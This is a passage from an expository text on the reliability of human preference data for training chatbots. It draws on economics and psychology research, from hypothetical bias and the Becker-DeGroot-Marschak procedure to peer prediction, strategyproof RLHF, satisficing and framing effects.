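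Later collections are larger but give a similar picture. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) gathered 462 estimates from 87 studies, with a mean ratio of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. Nine in ten estimates were below about 4. Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu's 2018 collection was larger still, with 908 estimates from 132 studies. The headline figures of "two or three times" and "about 40%" are thus both right, the first as a mean and the second as a median. A developer correcting a new survey should know which kind of study hers resembles before dividing by either.

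Researchers have been less able to explain why some studies show so much more bias than others. Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grows with the amount stated. By one of their calculations, a stated $10 corresponds to almost $10 of real money, but a stated $32.50 corresponds to only half that amount. Their simplest model, however, predicts that a stated $7 is already 1.84 times the real amount, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. Part of the pattern may also arise because anything that makes a questionnaire inflate answers produces stated amounts that are both large and far above the real ones.

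Murphy and colleagues also found less bias when people chose between options or accepted a price than when they named an amount. One explanation they offer is that choosing makes people think of the alternatives. Reviews disagree on other findings, such as whether bias is smaller for private goods, such as food, than for public ones, such as clean rivers. List and Gallet found less bias for private goods, a 2017 review by Foster and Burrows found more, and Atozou and colleagues found no clear difference overall, with medians of 1.41 and 1.39. The studies differ in too many ways at once for a regression to separate the causes reliably, and there is no accepted theory for deciding which causes to include.

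Two corrections have some support. With *cheap talk*, researchers use a script to tell respondents, before they answer, that people tend to overstate what they would pay. With a *certainty correction*, researchers ask respondents afterwards how sure they are and typically count an unsure yes as a no. In the regressions by Atozou and colleagues, cheap talk lowers the ratio by about a quarter and a certainty correction lowers it by almost half. The median ratio was 1.08 in estimates that used some correction and 1.58 in the rest. But part of this success comes from choosing how sure respondents must be for a yes to count, because a researcher who knows the real payments can choose the cut-off that matches them. Johnston and colleagues note that cheap talk does not always reduce the stated values and that it steers attention to the price.

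### Consequentiality

In 2007 Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued that the important question is whether respondents believe their answers could influence a decision that affects them. Respondents who believe this have a reason to think about the outcome they want. If they are sure the survey will influence nothing, any answer serves them equally well, and economic theory cannot predict which they will give. Economists call the belief that a survey may have such influence *consequentiality*. In the definition Johnston and colleagues use, a respondent must see some chance that her answer will affect the decision and must expect to pay if the change goes ahead.

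Consequentiality is necessary for a procedure to be *incentive-compatible*, which means that answering truthfully is in the respondent's own interest. It is not sufficient, because the form of the question also matters. When a resident votes on the fact-checking service at a stated price, an honest vote is never the worse choice. If the service is worth $15 to her and the price is $10, a yes vote that changes the result gets her something worth $15 for $10. At $20, a no vote that changes the result keeps her from paying more than the service is worth to her. If her vote does not change the result, she loses nothing by voting honestly.

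The argument fails if payment is voluntary. If the city asks whether she would donate $20, she might say yes to help get the service started, then keep her money once it existed. The argument also fails if the city asks for the most she would pay. If she expects the city to charge everyone the same tax whatever they say, she can help the project along by naming an enormous sum. If she expects her own tax to follow her answer, she can name zero. Johnston and colleagues report that open questions do attract many answers at both extremes. The argument can also fail with three options on the ballot, because she may do best to support her second choice if her favourite has no chance. For public goods, Johnston and colleagues therefore prefer to ask each person a single yes/no question, with a compulsory payment.

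Experiments broadly support the theory. Johnston and colleagues cite one by Laura Taylor and colleagues in which respondents gave higher values when they were not told how their answers would lead to a decision. It made no difference whether the stated rule was a vote or a posted price. Christian Vossler and colleagues (2012) found that people answered truthfully only when the decision rule committed them to paying and they saw more than a slight chance of influencing the outcome. The evidence across studies is more mixed. Atozou and colleagues found that incentive-compatible formats had no clear effect on the ratio in one of their models. In another, they reduced it by about a quarter for public goods but did not reduce it for private goods.

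The practical advice is to tell respondents who is paying for the survey and who will receive the results, and to describe a plausible way the change could come about. This advice is hard to reconcile with cheap talk, which works partly by reminding people that the question is hypothetical. Johnston and colleagues advise against any treatment that makes a survey seem less consequential. They also discourage harmful deception, so researchers cannot invent a forthcoming vote.

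An annotator who never learns what her judgements will change meets neither part of the definition. She sees no outcome that her answer could influence, and she pays nothing for it. Her job rewards things like finishing the batch or agreeing with whoever checks her work, which gives her little reason to think about the chatbot's future users.

Hypothetical bias can change an annotator's choice between two answers if she exaggerates the value of one more than the other. If she exaggerated both by the same factor, she would still pick the same one. She can easily approve of the advice to check the latest sources on South Africa's president because she isn't going to follow it, while a user in a hurry may find it a nuisance. Annotators may similarly reward thoroughness and caution more than they would if they had to read the chatbot's answers every day. This is a conjecture from surveys about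 taxes, rivers and groceries, but it is easy to test by comparing annotators' choices with those of people who need the answer.

The bias matters more directly for money amounts like those Whitfill and Slocum collected. These amounts were meant to add information about the size of improvements, but if people exaggerate more when they state $32 than when they state $10, the amounts will overstate the importance of large improvements relative to small ones.

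Developers could truthfully tell annotators how their judgements will change a chatbot, and choose annotators who will later use it. The annotators' answers would then have consequences for them, but the procedure still would not be incentive-compatible, because a group of annotators can sometimes make its favourite answer win by misreporting its other preferences. People who know their answers count have more reason to try this, although one annotator among thousands would have little influence.

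### Who answers

A survey like this can misrepresent the public even if people answer honestly. Johnston and colleagues define the population for a valuation as everyone whose welfare the change would affect. Researchers then need a *sampling frame*, a list from which they can draw people at random, and some of the people they draw will not respond. At each step, the people who remain may have different preferences from the population.

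The Exxon Valdez team approached a random sample of American households in person, which is the most expensive method. Most internet surveys instead use opt-in panels of volunteers. A survey company can set quotas so that the panel matches the census on age or sex, but the volunteers may still differ from everyone else in ways the census does not record, such as curiosity about technology. However, a review of 17 comparisons between internet surveys and other kinds found only small differences in the estimated values. Letters to random addresses can also produce a biased sample, because recipients can see the topic before they decide whether to reply. Johnston and colleagues report that the response rate is only weakly related to the bias from non-response, and that efforts to raise it sometimes make the bias worse.

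*Weighting* can correct known imbalances. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 40, but 800 of the 1,000 survey respondents are. If 70% of the younger respondents and 40% of the older ones prefer short answers, the raw result is 64%. Researchers calculate each group's weight by dividing its share of the population by its share of the respondents. Each younger respondent gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each older respondent gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted result is 55%.

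This correction makes the result less precise. The 200 older respondents now determine half of it, and the margin of error is about the same as for 640 equally weighted people. The correction also assumes that the older people who answered resemble those who did not. If the older members of an internet panel are fonder of chatbots than older people in general, giving their answers more weight multiplies the error they introduce.

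Preference datasets for reward models often give some annotators more weight than others without anyone having decided to. Ordinary training counts each comparison equally, so an annotator who labels 2,000 pairs has a hundred times the influence of one who labels 20. A developer could instead give each annotator equal weight, or weight groups to match the chatbot's users, but both methods require a record of who made each judgement.

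### Preference datasets with a survey attached

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM, the source of the South African example, to supply that record, and released it in 2024. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their background, their experience with chatbots and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. They described that behaviour in their own words and rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. They then held 8,011 conversations with chatbots. Some could be about anything, while others were meant to involve values or controversy. PRISM links each person's questionnaire to their ratings of the chatbots' responses, so researchers can compare what people said they wanted with what they rated highly.

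In the first turn of a conversation, up to four models answered the participant's message, and she rated each answer from 1 to 100 without knowing which model had written it. The conversation then continued with the model she had rated highest, so a participant who wanted a useful conversation had a small incentive to give her favourite the top score. She had no such incentive to score the other answers carefully, or to consider whether her favourite deserved 70 or 95, and not all of the ratings are consistent.

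Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through an online panel and matched their British and American samples to the census. Other countries have much thinner coverage. If participants were split evenly across the 75 countries, each would have about 20, and a percentage based on 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The conversations were also almost all in English, which excludes many of the people whose preferences a global dataset should record. PRISM can show that people from different places want different things from a chatbot, but it can't establish what people in a particular country, such as Kenya, generally prefer.

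Community Alignment, a larger dataset that Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2025, covers fewer countries in more depth. It contains almost 200,000 comparisons, many in languages other than English, by about 3,000 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Before collecting it, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries, compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models, and found that the people's preferences varied far more than the models' answers.

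This causes the same problem as a choice experiment in which an attribute never varies. If all the answers on offer reflect similar values, a traditionally minded user and a secular one may pick the same answer because neither is shown one they would have liked, and they will appear to agree. Better sampling of people cannot fix this. Zhang and colleagues therefore prompted a model to write sets of answers that deliberately expressed different values, and found that training methods learned the differences between users much better from these sets than from ordinary ones.

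## Choices with real consequences

A survey respondent who says she would pay $15 for a service rarely has to pay it. Experimenters can make her answer determine what she gets and what she pays, but then the payment rule affects what she says. If she pays whatever amount she names, she does best to name less than the service is worth to her, because paying its full worth would leave her no better off than going without.

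### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a rule that removes this reason to understate. Economists call it the BDM procedure. A researcher who wanted to know what a month's access to a chatbot is worth to someone would run it in four steps:

1. The researcher explains the rules and says that the price will be somewhere between $0 and $20.
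2. The buyer writes down the most she would pay, which is her bid.
3. The researcher draws a price at random.
4. If the price is no higher than the bid, the buyer gets the month's access and pays the price drawn. If the price is higher, she keeps her money and gets no access.

The bid settles whether she buys but has no effect on the price. Take a buyer to whom the month is worth exactly $12. Her gain is $12 minus the price if she buys, and zero if she does not:

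| Price drawn | Bid of $9 | Bid of $12 | Bid of $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| $10 | 0 | +$2 | +$2 |
| $14 | 0 | 0 | −$2 |
| $18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding $9 or $15 never leaves her better off than the honest bid of $12. A bid of $9 changes the result only when the price falls between $9 and $12, in which case she misses a bargain. A bid of $15 changes it only when the price falls between $12 and $15, and she then pays more than the month is worth to her.

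But small mistakes cost her little. If every price from $0 to $20 is equally likely, bidding $3 too high or too low costs her 22.5 cents on average, and being $1 off costs her 2.5 cents, so a buyer who finds the rules confusing has little reason to work them out.

A *price list* replaces the bid with a column of simple choices. Each row offers the good or a sum of money, and the sum rises from row to row. The respondent chooses in every row, and the researcher then carries out the choice from one row drawn at random. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) used such lists to measure attitudes to risk. In one list, each row offered a choice between an even chance of winning $8 and a sure amount, which rose from $0 to $8 in steps of 80 cents. Someone who takes the gamble over a sure $3.20 but prefers a sure $4 values the gamble at between $3.20 and $4.

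Whitfill and Slocum's annotators said how much they would pay for better answers, and a developer could use either method to have annotators bid real money. But a user has to read both answers to compare them, and once she has read the better one, nobody can withhold it if her bid is too low. The developer could instead let users bid on which of two models will answer their questions for the next week.

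### A card worth two dollars

Researchers can't normally check whether a BDM bid is right, because they don't know what the good is worth to the bidder. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) avoided this problem by giving students a card that they could exchange for $2 in cash. The students named the lowest price at which they would sell it back. If a randomly drawn price was at least that high, they received the drawn price. Otherwise, they redeemed the card for $2. The best price to name was therefore $2. *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load* (Drichoutis and Nayga, 2020) reports that only 16.7% of the students came within 5 cents of it.

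The errors had a pattern, because some students seemed to think that the lowest offer would win and the winner would receive the price she had named, as in a first-price auction. Under those rules nobody would ask for only $2, because selling a $2 card for $2 gains nothing. Under the actual rules, a student who asks for $3 keeps the card when the drawn price is $2.50, and so misses a gain of 50 cents.

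An economist who saw the $3 but did not know the card's value might conclude that owning the card had made the student fond of it. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, a pattern known as the *endowment effect*. Cason and Plott warned that mistakes about the rules can look like unusual preferences like this.

Later experiments cast doubt on the explanation that students mistake BDM for a first-price auction. If that were so, they should do well in a real one. *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicated the errors, but the misconception that fitted the BDM answers could not also explain what people chose in closely related tasks.

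Drichoutis and Nayga ran a similar comparison with 269 students in Athens. Their card was worth €5 and the drawn price lay between €0 and €8. Half the students sold at the drawn price, as in BDM, and half at the price they had named. The best offer was €5 under the first rule and €6.50 under the second, so a student who confused the two would have named €6.50 in the BDM task, losing only 14 cents on average. Drichoutis and Nayga found no evidence of this confusion. They also had some students remember a string of six letters while deciding, and the others a single letter. With six letters, the BDM offers became close to random, whereas offers under the other rule hardly changed. Students who scored well on a reasoning test were largely unaffected. None of the students had a practice round, so the results describe people new to the procedure.

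People may find BDM difficult partly because it takes some reasoning to see why honesty is best. In 2017, Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, under which a rule is *obviously strategy-proof* if the worst result of answering honestly is at least as good as the best result of any other answer. BDM fails this test. A student who asks €6 for her €5 card may sell it for €8, while one who asks €5 may end up with €5. She has to notice that asking €5 would also have sold the card for €8. Li found that people made the best choice significantly more often in an auction where the price climbs until they drop out than in a sealed-bid auction that is equivalent in theory.

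Confusion does not explain the endowment effect, though. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, a 2014 CESifo working paper, used a price-list version of BDM and found that the effect was robust even among subjects who valued a known sum of money correctly and could calculate what their choices would earn. Experimenters can therefore include an item of known value to learn which bids to trust, but a bid from someone who understands the rules may still depend on whether she is buying or selling.

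### Incentives that people misread

Economists also pay people to report their beliefs, since choices depend on what people expect as well as what they want. A user may pick the cheaper chatbot because she thinks it is just as accurate. Many economists now prefer the *binarized scoring rule*, in which a person's report changes their chance of winning a fixed prize.

Danz and colleagues tested this rule on a question whose answer was in front of the participants. A computer selected a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance that it was red, say 8 in 10. Participants then had to state that chance. Someone who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. With a true chance of 80%, this gives:

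| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Honestly reporting 80% gives the highest expected score, but the margin is small. Reporting 70% instead loses 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue, so it scores one point less on average. It can still look attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue.

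In the 2020 version of the study, 41.5% of reports were false when participants could see the odds attached to each report, and only 15% of participants told the truth in all ten rounds. About a quarter of reports were false when the true chance was 50%, and more than half were false when it was further from 50%. The false reports tended towards 50%. A second group saw no odds and was told only that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. This group made fewer false reports, and these did not tend towards 50%. A third group learned the odds gradually, from feedback after each round. It began as truthful as the second group and ended as untruthful as the first.

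Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, turned this approach into a test of whether a procedure is incentive-compatible in practice, with two conditions. Telling people more about the incentives should make them more truthful. And if people see only the rewards, with no question about beliefs, most should pick the reward that is best according to theory. To check the second condition, the researchers showed participants the pairs of winning chances from the table and a fixed probability of red, and asked which pair they wanted. A large majority did not choose the best pair, and their choices again moved towards the middle. The binarized scoring rule fails both conditions.

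The distortion can change a study's conclusions. In 2007 Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why men more often chose to compete in a tournament. Danz and colleagues repeated the study twice, first without showing participants the odds and then with the odds shown. The version without the odds reproduced the original result. In the other, reported beliefs bunched towards the middle, the gender gap in confidence disappeared, and confidence no longer helped explain who competed.

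Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review other tests of this kind and conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful answers. But earlier studies cited in the 2022 paper found that paid reports were better than unpaid ones, and that rules which reward honesty in theory did better than rules which do not. The urn experiment only required people to read a number off a screen, so it doesn't test how much payment helps when people have to think. The results suggest telling people that an honest answer pays best and leaving out the table of odds.

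A developer could run the first half of the test on annotators by explaining a bonus formula in full to half of them and telling the others only that careful, honest judgements earn the most. She would then compare how the two groups judge pairs in which one answer contains a plain factual error.

### Paying annotators without an answer key

In BDM the buyer takes home what she bid for, but an annotator has no use for the answers she judges, so an employer who wants careful judgements has to reward them directly. This is easiest when a judgement can be right or wrong. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) describes an experiment in which 307 people labelled images for a base payment of £4.50. Some could earn a further £3 for accuracy, and some worked from clearer rules. Those with both the bonus and the clearer rules were the most accurate, at 86.7%, but this does not show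 the effect of the bonus alone.

Preference questions usually have no correct answer, so developers can't simply pay annotators for being right. One solution is to mix in *golden questions*, whose answers the developer already knows, and reward annotators for getting them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) applies this to preference data. Golden questions must be ones that all careful readers would answer the same way, such as a pair in which one response names the wrong president. They can show whether an annotator is reading, but they give her no extra reason to think hard about tone or length.

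Developers can also have an expert re-judge a sample of each annotator's pairs. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the usual method in industry. They argue that it works badly for preferences, because a careful annotator may have different tastes from the expert. They model a careless annotator as someone who chooses at random on some pairs, and propose measuring how often annotators agree with their own earlier judgements.

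Checking annotators against their own earlier labels can expose random guessing with fewer pairs than checking them against an expert. As a rough calculation, suppose a careful annotator agrees with the expert on 60% of pairs and a coin-flipper on 50%. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 270 pairs. If the careful annotator always repeats her own choices, five repeated pairs are enough, because a coin-flipper has only a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five earlier labels. Real annotators are less consistent, so the advantage is smaller in practice. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either would also pass the repeat check.

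The same researchers compare two ways to base pay on such checks. A *binary* contract pays a bonus if the annotator's score passes a threshold, and a *linear* contract pays in proportion to the score. Both leave the employer worse off than if she could observe the annotator's care directly. Checking four times as many pairs reduces this loss to about a quarter of its original size under the linear contract and a little under half under the binary one. These are mathematical results about annotators who weigh pay against effort, and nobody has yet confirmed them by varying the pay of people who compare chatbot answers.

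Unpaid users who judge answers need a different check. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. The method also gives less weight to careful users whose tastes differ from those of whoever decided which model was better.

### Scoring annotators against one another

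*Peer prediction* scores annotators by comparing their choices with those of other annotators, so it needs no answer key. If every agreement earned a payment, annotators could all get paid by always choosing the left-hand answer. One common remedy rewards annotators for agreeing on the same pair of answers and subtracts the agreement expected between their choices on unrelated pairs.

Suppose two annotators judge many pairs of answers, and the better answer is on the left in half of the pairs. Each annotator earns a point when both choose the same side of a pair, and loses a point when her choice on one pair matches her colleague's choice on a different pair. If both judge carefully and agree on 80% of pairs, each earns 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3 points per pair on average. If one of them clicks at random, she earns 0.5 − 0.5, or nothing, on average. If both always click on the left, they earn 1 −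 1, again nothing.

More general versions pay each person according to how much her labels reveal about her colleague's. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) gives the example of hospitals that label medical images whose true diagnosis nobody knows. If a hospital can only report its judgement or distort it, distortion can reduce but not increase what its labels reveal about the other hospital's, so it earns the most by reporting honestly.

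However, if both annotators pick the longer answer every time, they agree on every pair and each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, more than they would get for careful reading. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that peer prediction allows outcomes like this, in which everyone skips the work of evaluating. They obtained stronger guarantees from a simpler scheme that checks a random selection of judgements against those of a trusted evaluator, pays for agreement on these, and pays a flat amount for the rest. This works for factual errors, but on matters of taste it brings back the problem that the expert has tastes of her own.

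Differences in taste are also a problem for peer prediction. An annotator whose honest answers match her colleague's on only 40% of pairs earns 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 points. She would do better by clicking at random, and better still by reporting the opposite of what she thinks.

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, gives people with minority tastes a fairer chance. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

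score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Here the average is a geometric mean. Respondents also earn more for accurate predictions. The method relies on people reasonably treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think.

In a small example, users prefer either brief or cautious answers. Everyone knows that the share who prefer brief answers is either 60% or 20%, and considers these equally likely beforehand. A user who prefers brief answers takes her own taste as a sign that the share is 60%, and predicts 50% on average. A user who prefers cautious answers predicts 33%. If everyone else is honest, the expected scores are:

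| The user prefers | Score if she reports "brief" | Score if she reports "cautious" |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answers | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Cautious answers | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of user do best by telling the truth. A user who prefers brief answers expects others to underestimate how many people share her taste, so she expects her own answer to be surprisingly common. The example assumes that users start from the same beliefs and work out the probabilities correctly, and few annotators would understand the logic of the formula. Given the results on the binarized scoring rule, explaining the formula may not make them more honest.

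How employers convert scores into pay also matters. Most peer prediction schemes ensure only that honesty gives the best *average* score, which is enough if pay rises in proportion to the score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show that this guarantee can fail under other pay schemes. If only the top tenth of annotators get a bonus, for instance, an annotator may gain from a strategy that lowers her average score but occasionally produces a very high one. They therefore want an honest annotator to be at least as likely as a dishonest one to pass any given threshold. No existing scheme achieved this without strong assumptions, so they designed one for judgements with two possible answers, which include most comparisons of chatbot responses.

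Researchers have also begun to apply peer prediction to language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model earns a higher score when its answer helps a second, possibly weaker, model predict what a third model will answer. This avoids the need for human labels on some questions, but models that share a mistake can predict one another well, so a wrong answer can still score highly.

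### Annotators who want to influence the model

Payment schemes usually assume that annotators care about money and effort. Some people may care more about how the chatbot turns out, and the Borda count is not the only rule they could exploit. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, construct an example with two annotators. In terms of chatbot answers, the first cares only about brevity and the second only about sources. The developer can train the chatbot to give one of two kinds of answer, and wants the one with the higher total utility:

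| | Utility to the first annotator | Utility to the second annotator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly brief, with some sources | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Very brief, no sources | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both annotators are honest, the developer chooses the fairly brief answers. But the first annotator can label pairs as though she disliked sources as much as she likes brevity. Her apparent utility from the fairly brief answers then falls to zero. This reduces the two annotators' total for those answers to 0.5, so the developer chooses the very brief ones. Her true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second annotator's falls to zero.

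Charging each annotator for the loss her labels cause to others could remove this temptation, because the first annotator would then pay 0.5 to gain 0.25. Several research groups have adapted such payment rules to RLHF, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical and look for a training method that makes honesty the best strategy for annotators without them.

If a training method always makes honesty the best policy for each of k annotators, there are provably situations in which the chatbot achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof treats training as an election and uses a theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two options fixed in advance. With ten annotators, following one may mean ignoring the other nine, and restricting the choice to two options may exclude everything that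 people like. Allowing manipulation is also risky, because a single annotator can make one existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including her, cares about.

These are worst cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise for milder ones. They estimate how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of an answer, take the median weight for each feature, and allow for uncertainty in the estimates. If three annotators' weights for sources are 0, 1 and 2, both the mean and the median are 1. If the third reports 20 instead, the mean rises to 7 but the median stays at 1. If the third still reports 2 but the first reports 5, the median rises to 2, further from the 0 she wants. The median also stays at 1 if the third annotator really does care enough to give sources a weight of 20.

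Under this method an annotator may still gain a little by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks as she labels more pairs. The chatbot comes closer to the best possible average utility as the number of annotators and the number of labels from each both grow. The proofs assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can vary each feature independently of the others.

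Contract annotators seldom use the chatbot they help to train, so they have little reason to manipulate it. Their fatigue and hurry are probably a greater danger. Manipulation is a more serious concern when a developer collects votes from the public, because people with a stake in the result can choose to take part.

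## Answers that do not reflect a stable preference

An incentive-compatible question gives people a reason to report their preferences honestly, but some people have no preference to report. Others form one while they answer, and might form a different one if the question were asked differently. Political scientists and psychologists have studied both problems for more than sixty years, mostly by asking the same people for the same judgement twice.

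### Non-attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse published the best-known evidence that survey answers can fail to reflect a stable preference in 1964. Interviewers had asked the same American voters the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had picked sides at random. Their party loyalty was far more stable.

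People can change their minds, so unstable answers alone do not show that they had no opinion. Converse used the third interview to separate these explanations. If opinions had drifted gradually, a voter's 1958 answer should have predicted her 1960 answer better than her 1956 answer did. The two earlier answers predicted it about equally well. Converse concluded that some voters had a fixed opinion and nearly all the rest answered as if at random. If 65% of voters repeat their answer, this account implies that 30% have a fixed opinion and half of the other 70% repeat theirs by chance. The account fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of voters had a real opinion on that question. The account fitted less well for other questions, on which a few people apparently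 did change their minds.

A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Bad wording could also make answers unstable, so Converse looked at people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview. These people answered the standard question on that issue much more consistently, almost as consistently as people reported their party. The wording therefore worked for people who cared about the issue, though it may still have confused others.

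Asking people the same question repeatedly is better for estimating how many answer at random than for identifying who does. Someone who chooses between two answers by flipping a coin has a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer all three times they are asked. If 70% of voters answer this way and the rest never change their answer, more than a third of the voters who give the same answer all three times are coin-flippers.

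### Satisficing

Some people could form an opinion but do not make the effort. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the term *satisficing*, which means settling for something good enough, to survey answers. To answer carefully, a respondent must work out what the question means, search her memory, combine what she finds into a judgement and match it to one of the options. A satisficing respondent shortens or skips these steps. She may take the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the interviewer suggests, give every item in a list the same rating or pick at random. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the question is hard, the respondent finds such thinking difficult or she has little motivation.

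Krosnick's article is theoretical and gives no overall figure for how common satisficing is. Tosch and Berger (2014), in *SURVEYMAN*, cite a study by Downs and colleagues in which nearly 40% of respondents on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, answered randomly. That figure is old and comes from one platform. Tosch and Berger also warn that workers easily recognise the *attention checks* that researchers add to catch careless respondents. They quote a worker who rushed through badly paid surveys but made sure to pass the checks.

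Paying an annotator more may persuade her to read two long answers carefully, but it is less likely to give her a preference between two legal arguments she cannot follow.

### Preference reversals

Even attentive people with something at stake may rank two options one way when they choose and the other way when they name a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed this with pairs of bets such as these:

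| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | +$3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | +$3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. A student's answers conflicted if she chose the safe bet but asked more for the long shot, say $6 rather than $3.90. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safe bet. Choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet was rare, and 144 students never did it.

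Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the result by suggesting that people price a bet by starting from the prize and lowering it, but not enough, to allow for the odds and the possible loss. The students priced the long shots $3.56 above their average result and the safe bets 7 cents below. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this explanation. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher, but the prize made almost no difference to which bet they chose. The possible loss strongly affected their choices and had no comparable effect on their prices.

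Random mistakes cannot explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student has one true ranking and sometimes misreports it, either when choosing or when pricing. If p is the chance that a student truly prefers the safe bet, the results of the first experiment require p × (1 − p) to equal 0.295, but that product can never exceed 0.25. The model comes closest when p is one half, and it then predicts that the two kinds of mismatch are equally common. Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the reverse in 3.1%.

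In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money and set their prices under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, after long explanations and practice. Six reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five reversed sometimes. The experimenter later interviewed 11 students and urged them to remove the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed one only after hearing how someone could keep taking their points by trading the bets with them in a circle, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

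For AI developers, these results mean that ratings, prices and choices may not all measure the same utility. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators named amounts of money that contained information their choices lacked. Some of that information may reflect how much each improvement matters to them, but some may reflect how people set prices, for example by starting from the cost of a familiar subscription.

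### Framing and constructed preferences

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die for certain and one with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of that group chose the certain option, although it was the same programme described in terms of deaths. Psychologists call a change in people's choices caused by the wording of the options a *framing effect*.

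Asking more people would not have removed the difference. A million readers of the first version would only have measured the 72% more precisely.

In 1995 Slovic described findings like these as "the construction of preference". A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. It may still reflect things the person cares about. Someone who thinks of the 200 survivors and someone who thinks of the 400 deaths both care about saving lives, but researchers cannot assume that either would give the same answer if the question were worded differently.

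### A taxonomy for annotations

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF. They argue that developers should establish whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of answer, each with its own remedy:

| Type of answer | What happened | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but answered anyway | Drop the answer or give it less weight |
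| Constructed preference | She formed a preference from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | She misunderstood the task or did not read properly | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | She reported a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Train on it |

They propose four tests to tell the types apart:

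- *Temporal consistency*: the annotator judges the same item again later. Low consistency suggests a non-attitude.
- *Framing consistency*: she judges a rewording with the same meaning. Low consistency suggests a constructed preference.
- *Order consistency*: she sees the same two answers in the opposite order. Low consistency suggests satisficing.
- *Cross-item consistency*: she judges several items that involve the same value. Low consistency suggests that she has no view on it, or an unsettled one.

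For the first three tests, her score is the share of repeats on which her two answers match. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest counting two ratings on a 100-point scale as a match if they are within 15 points of each other. They ran the temporal test on the ratings in PRISM and the framing test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

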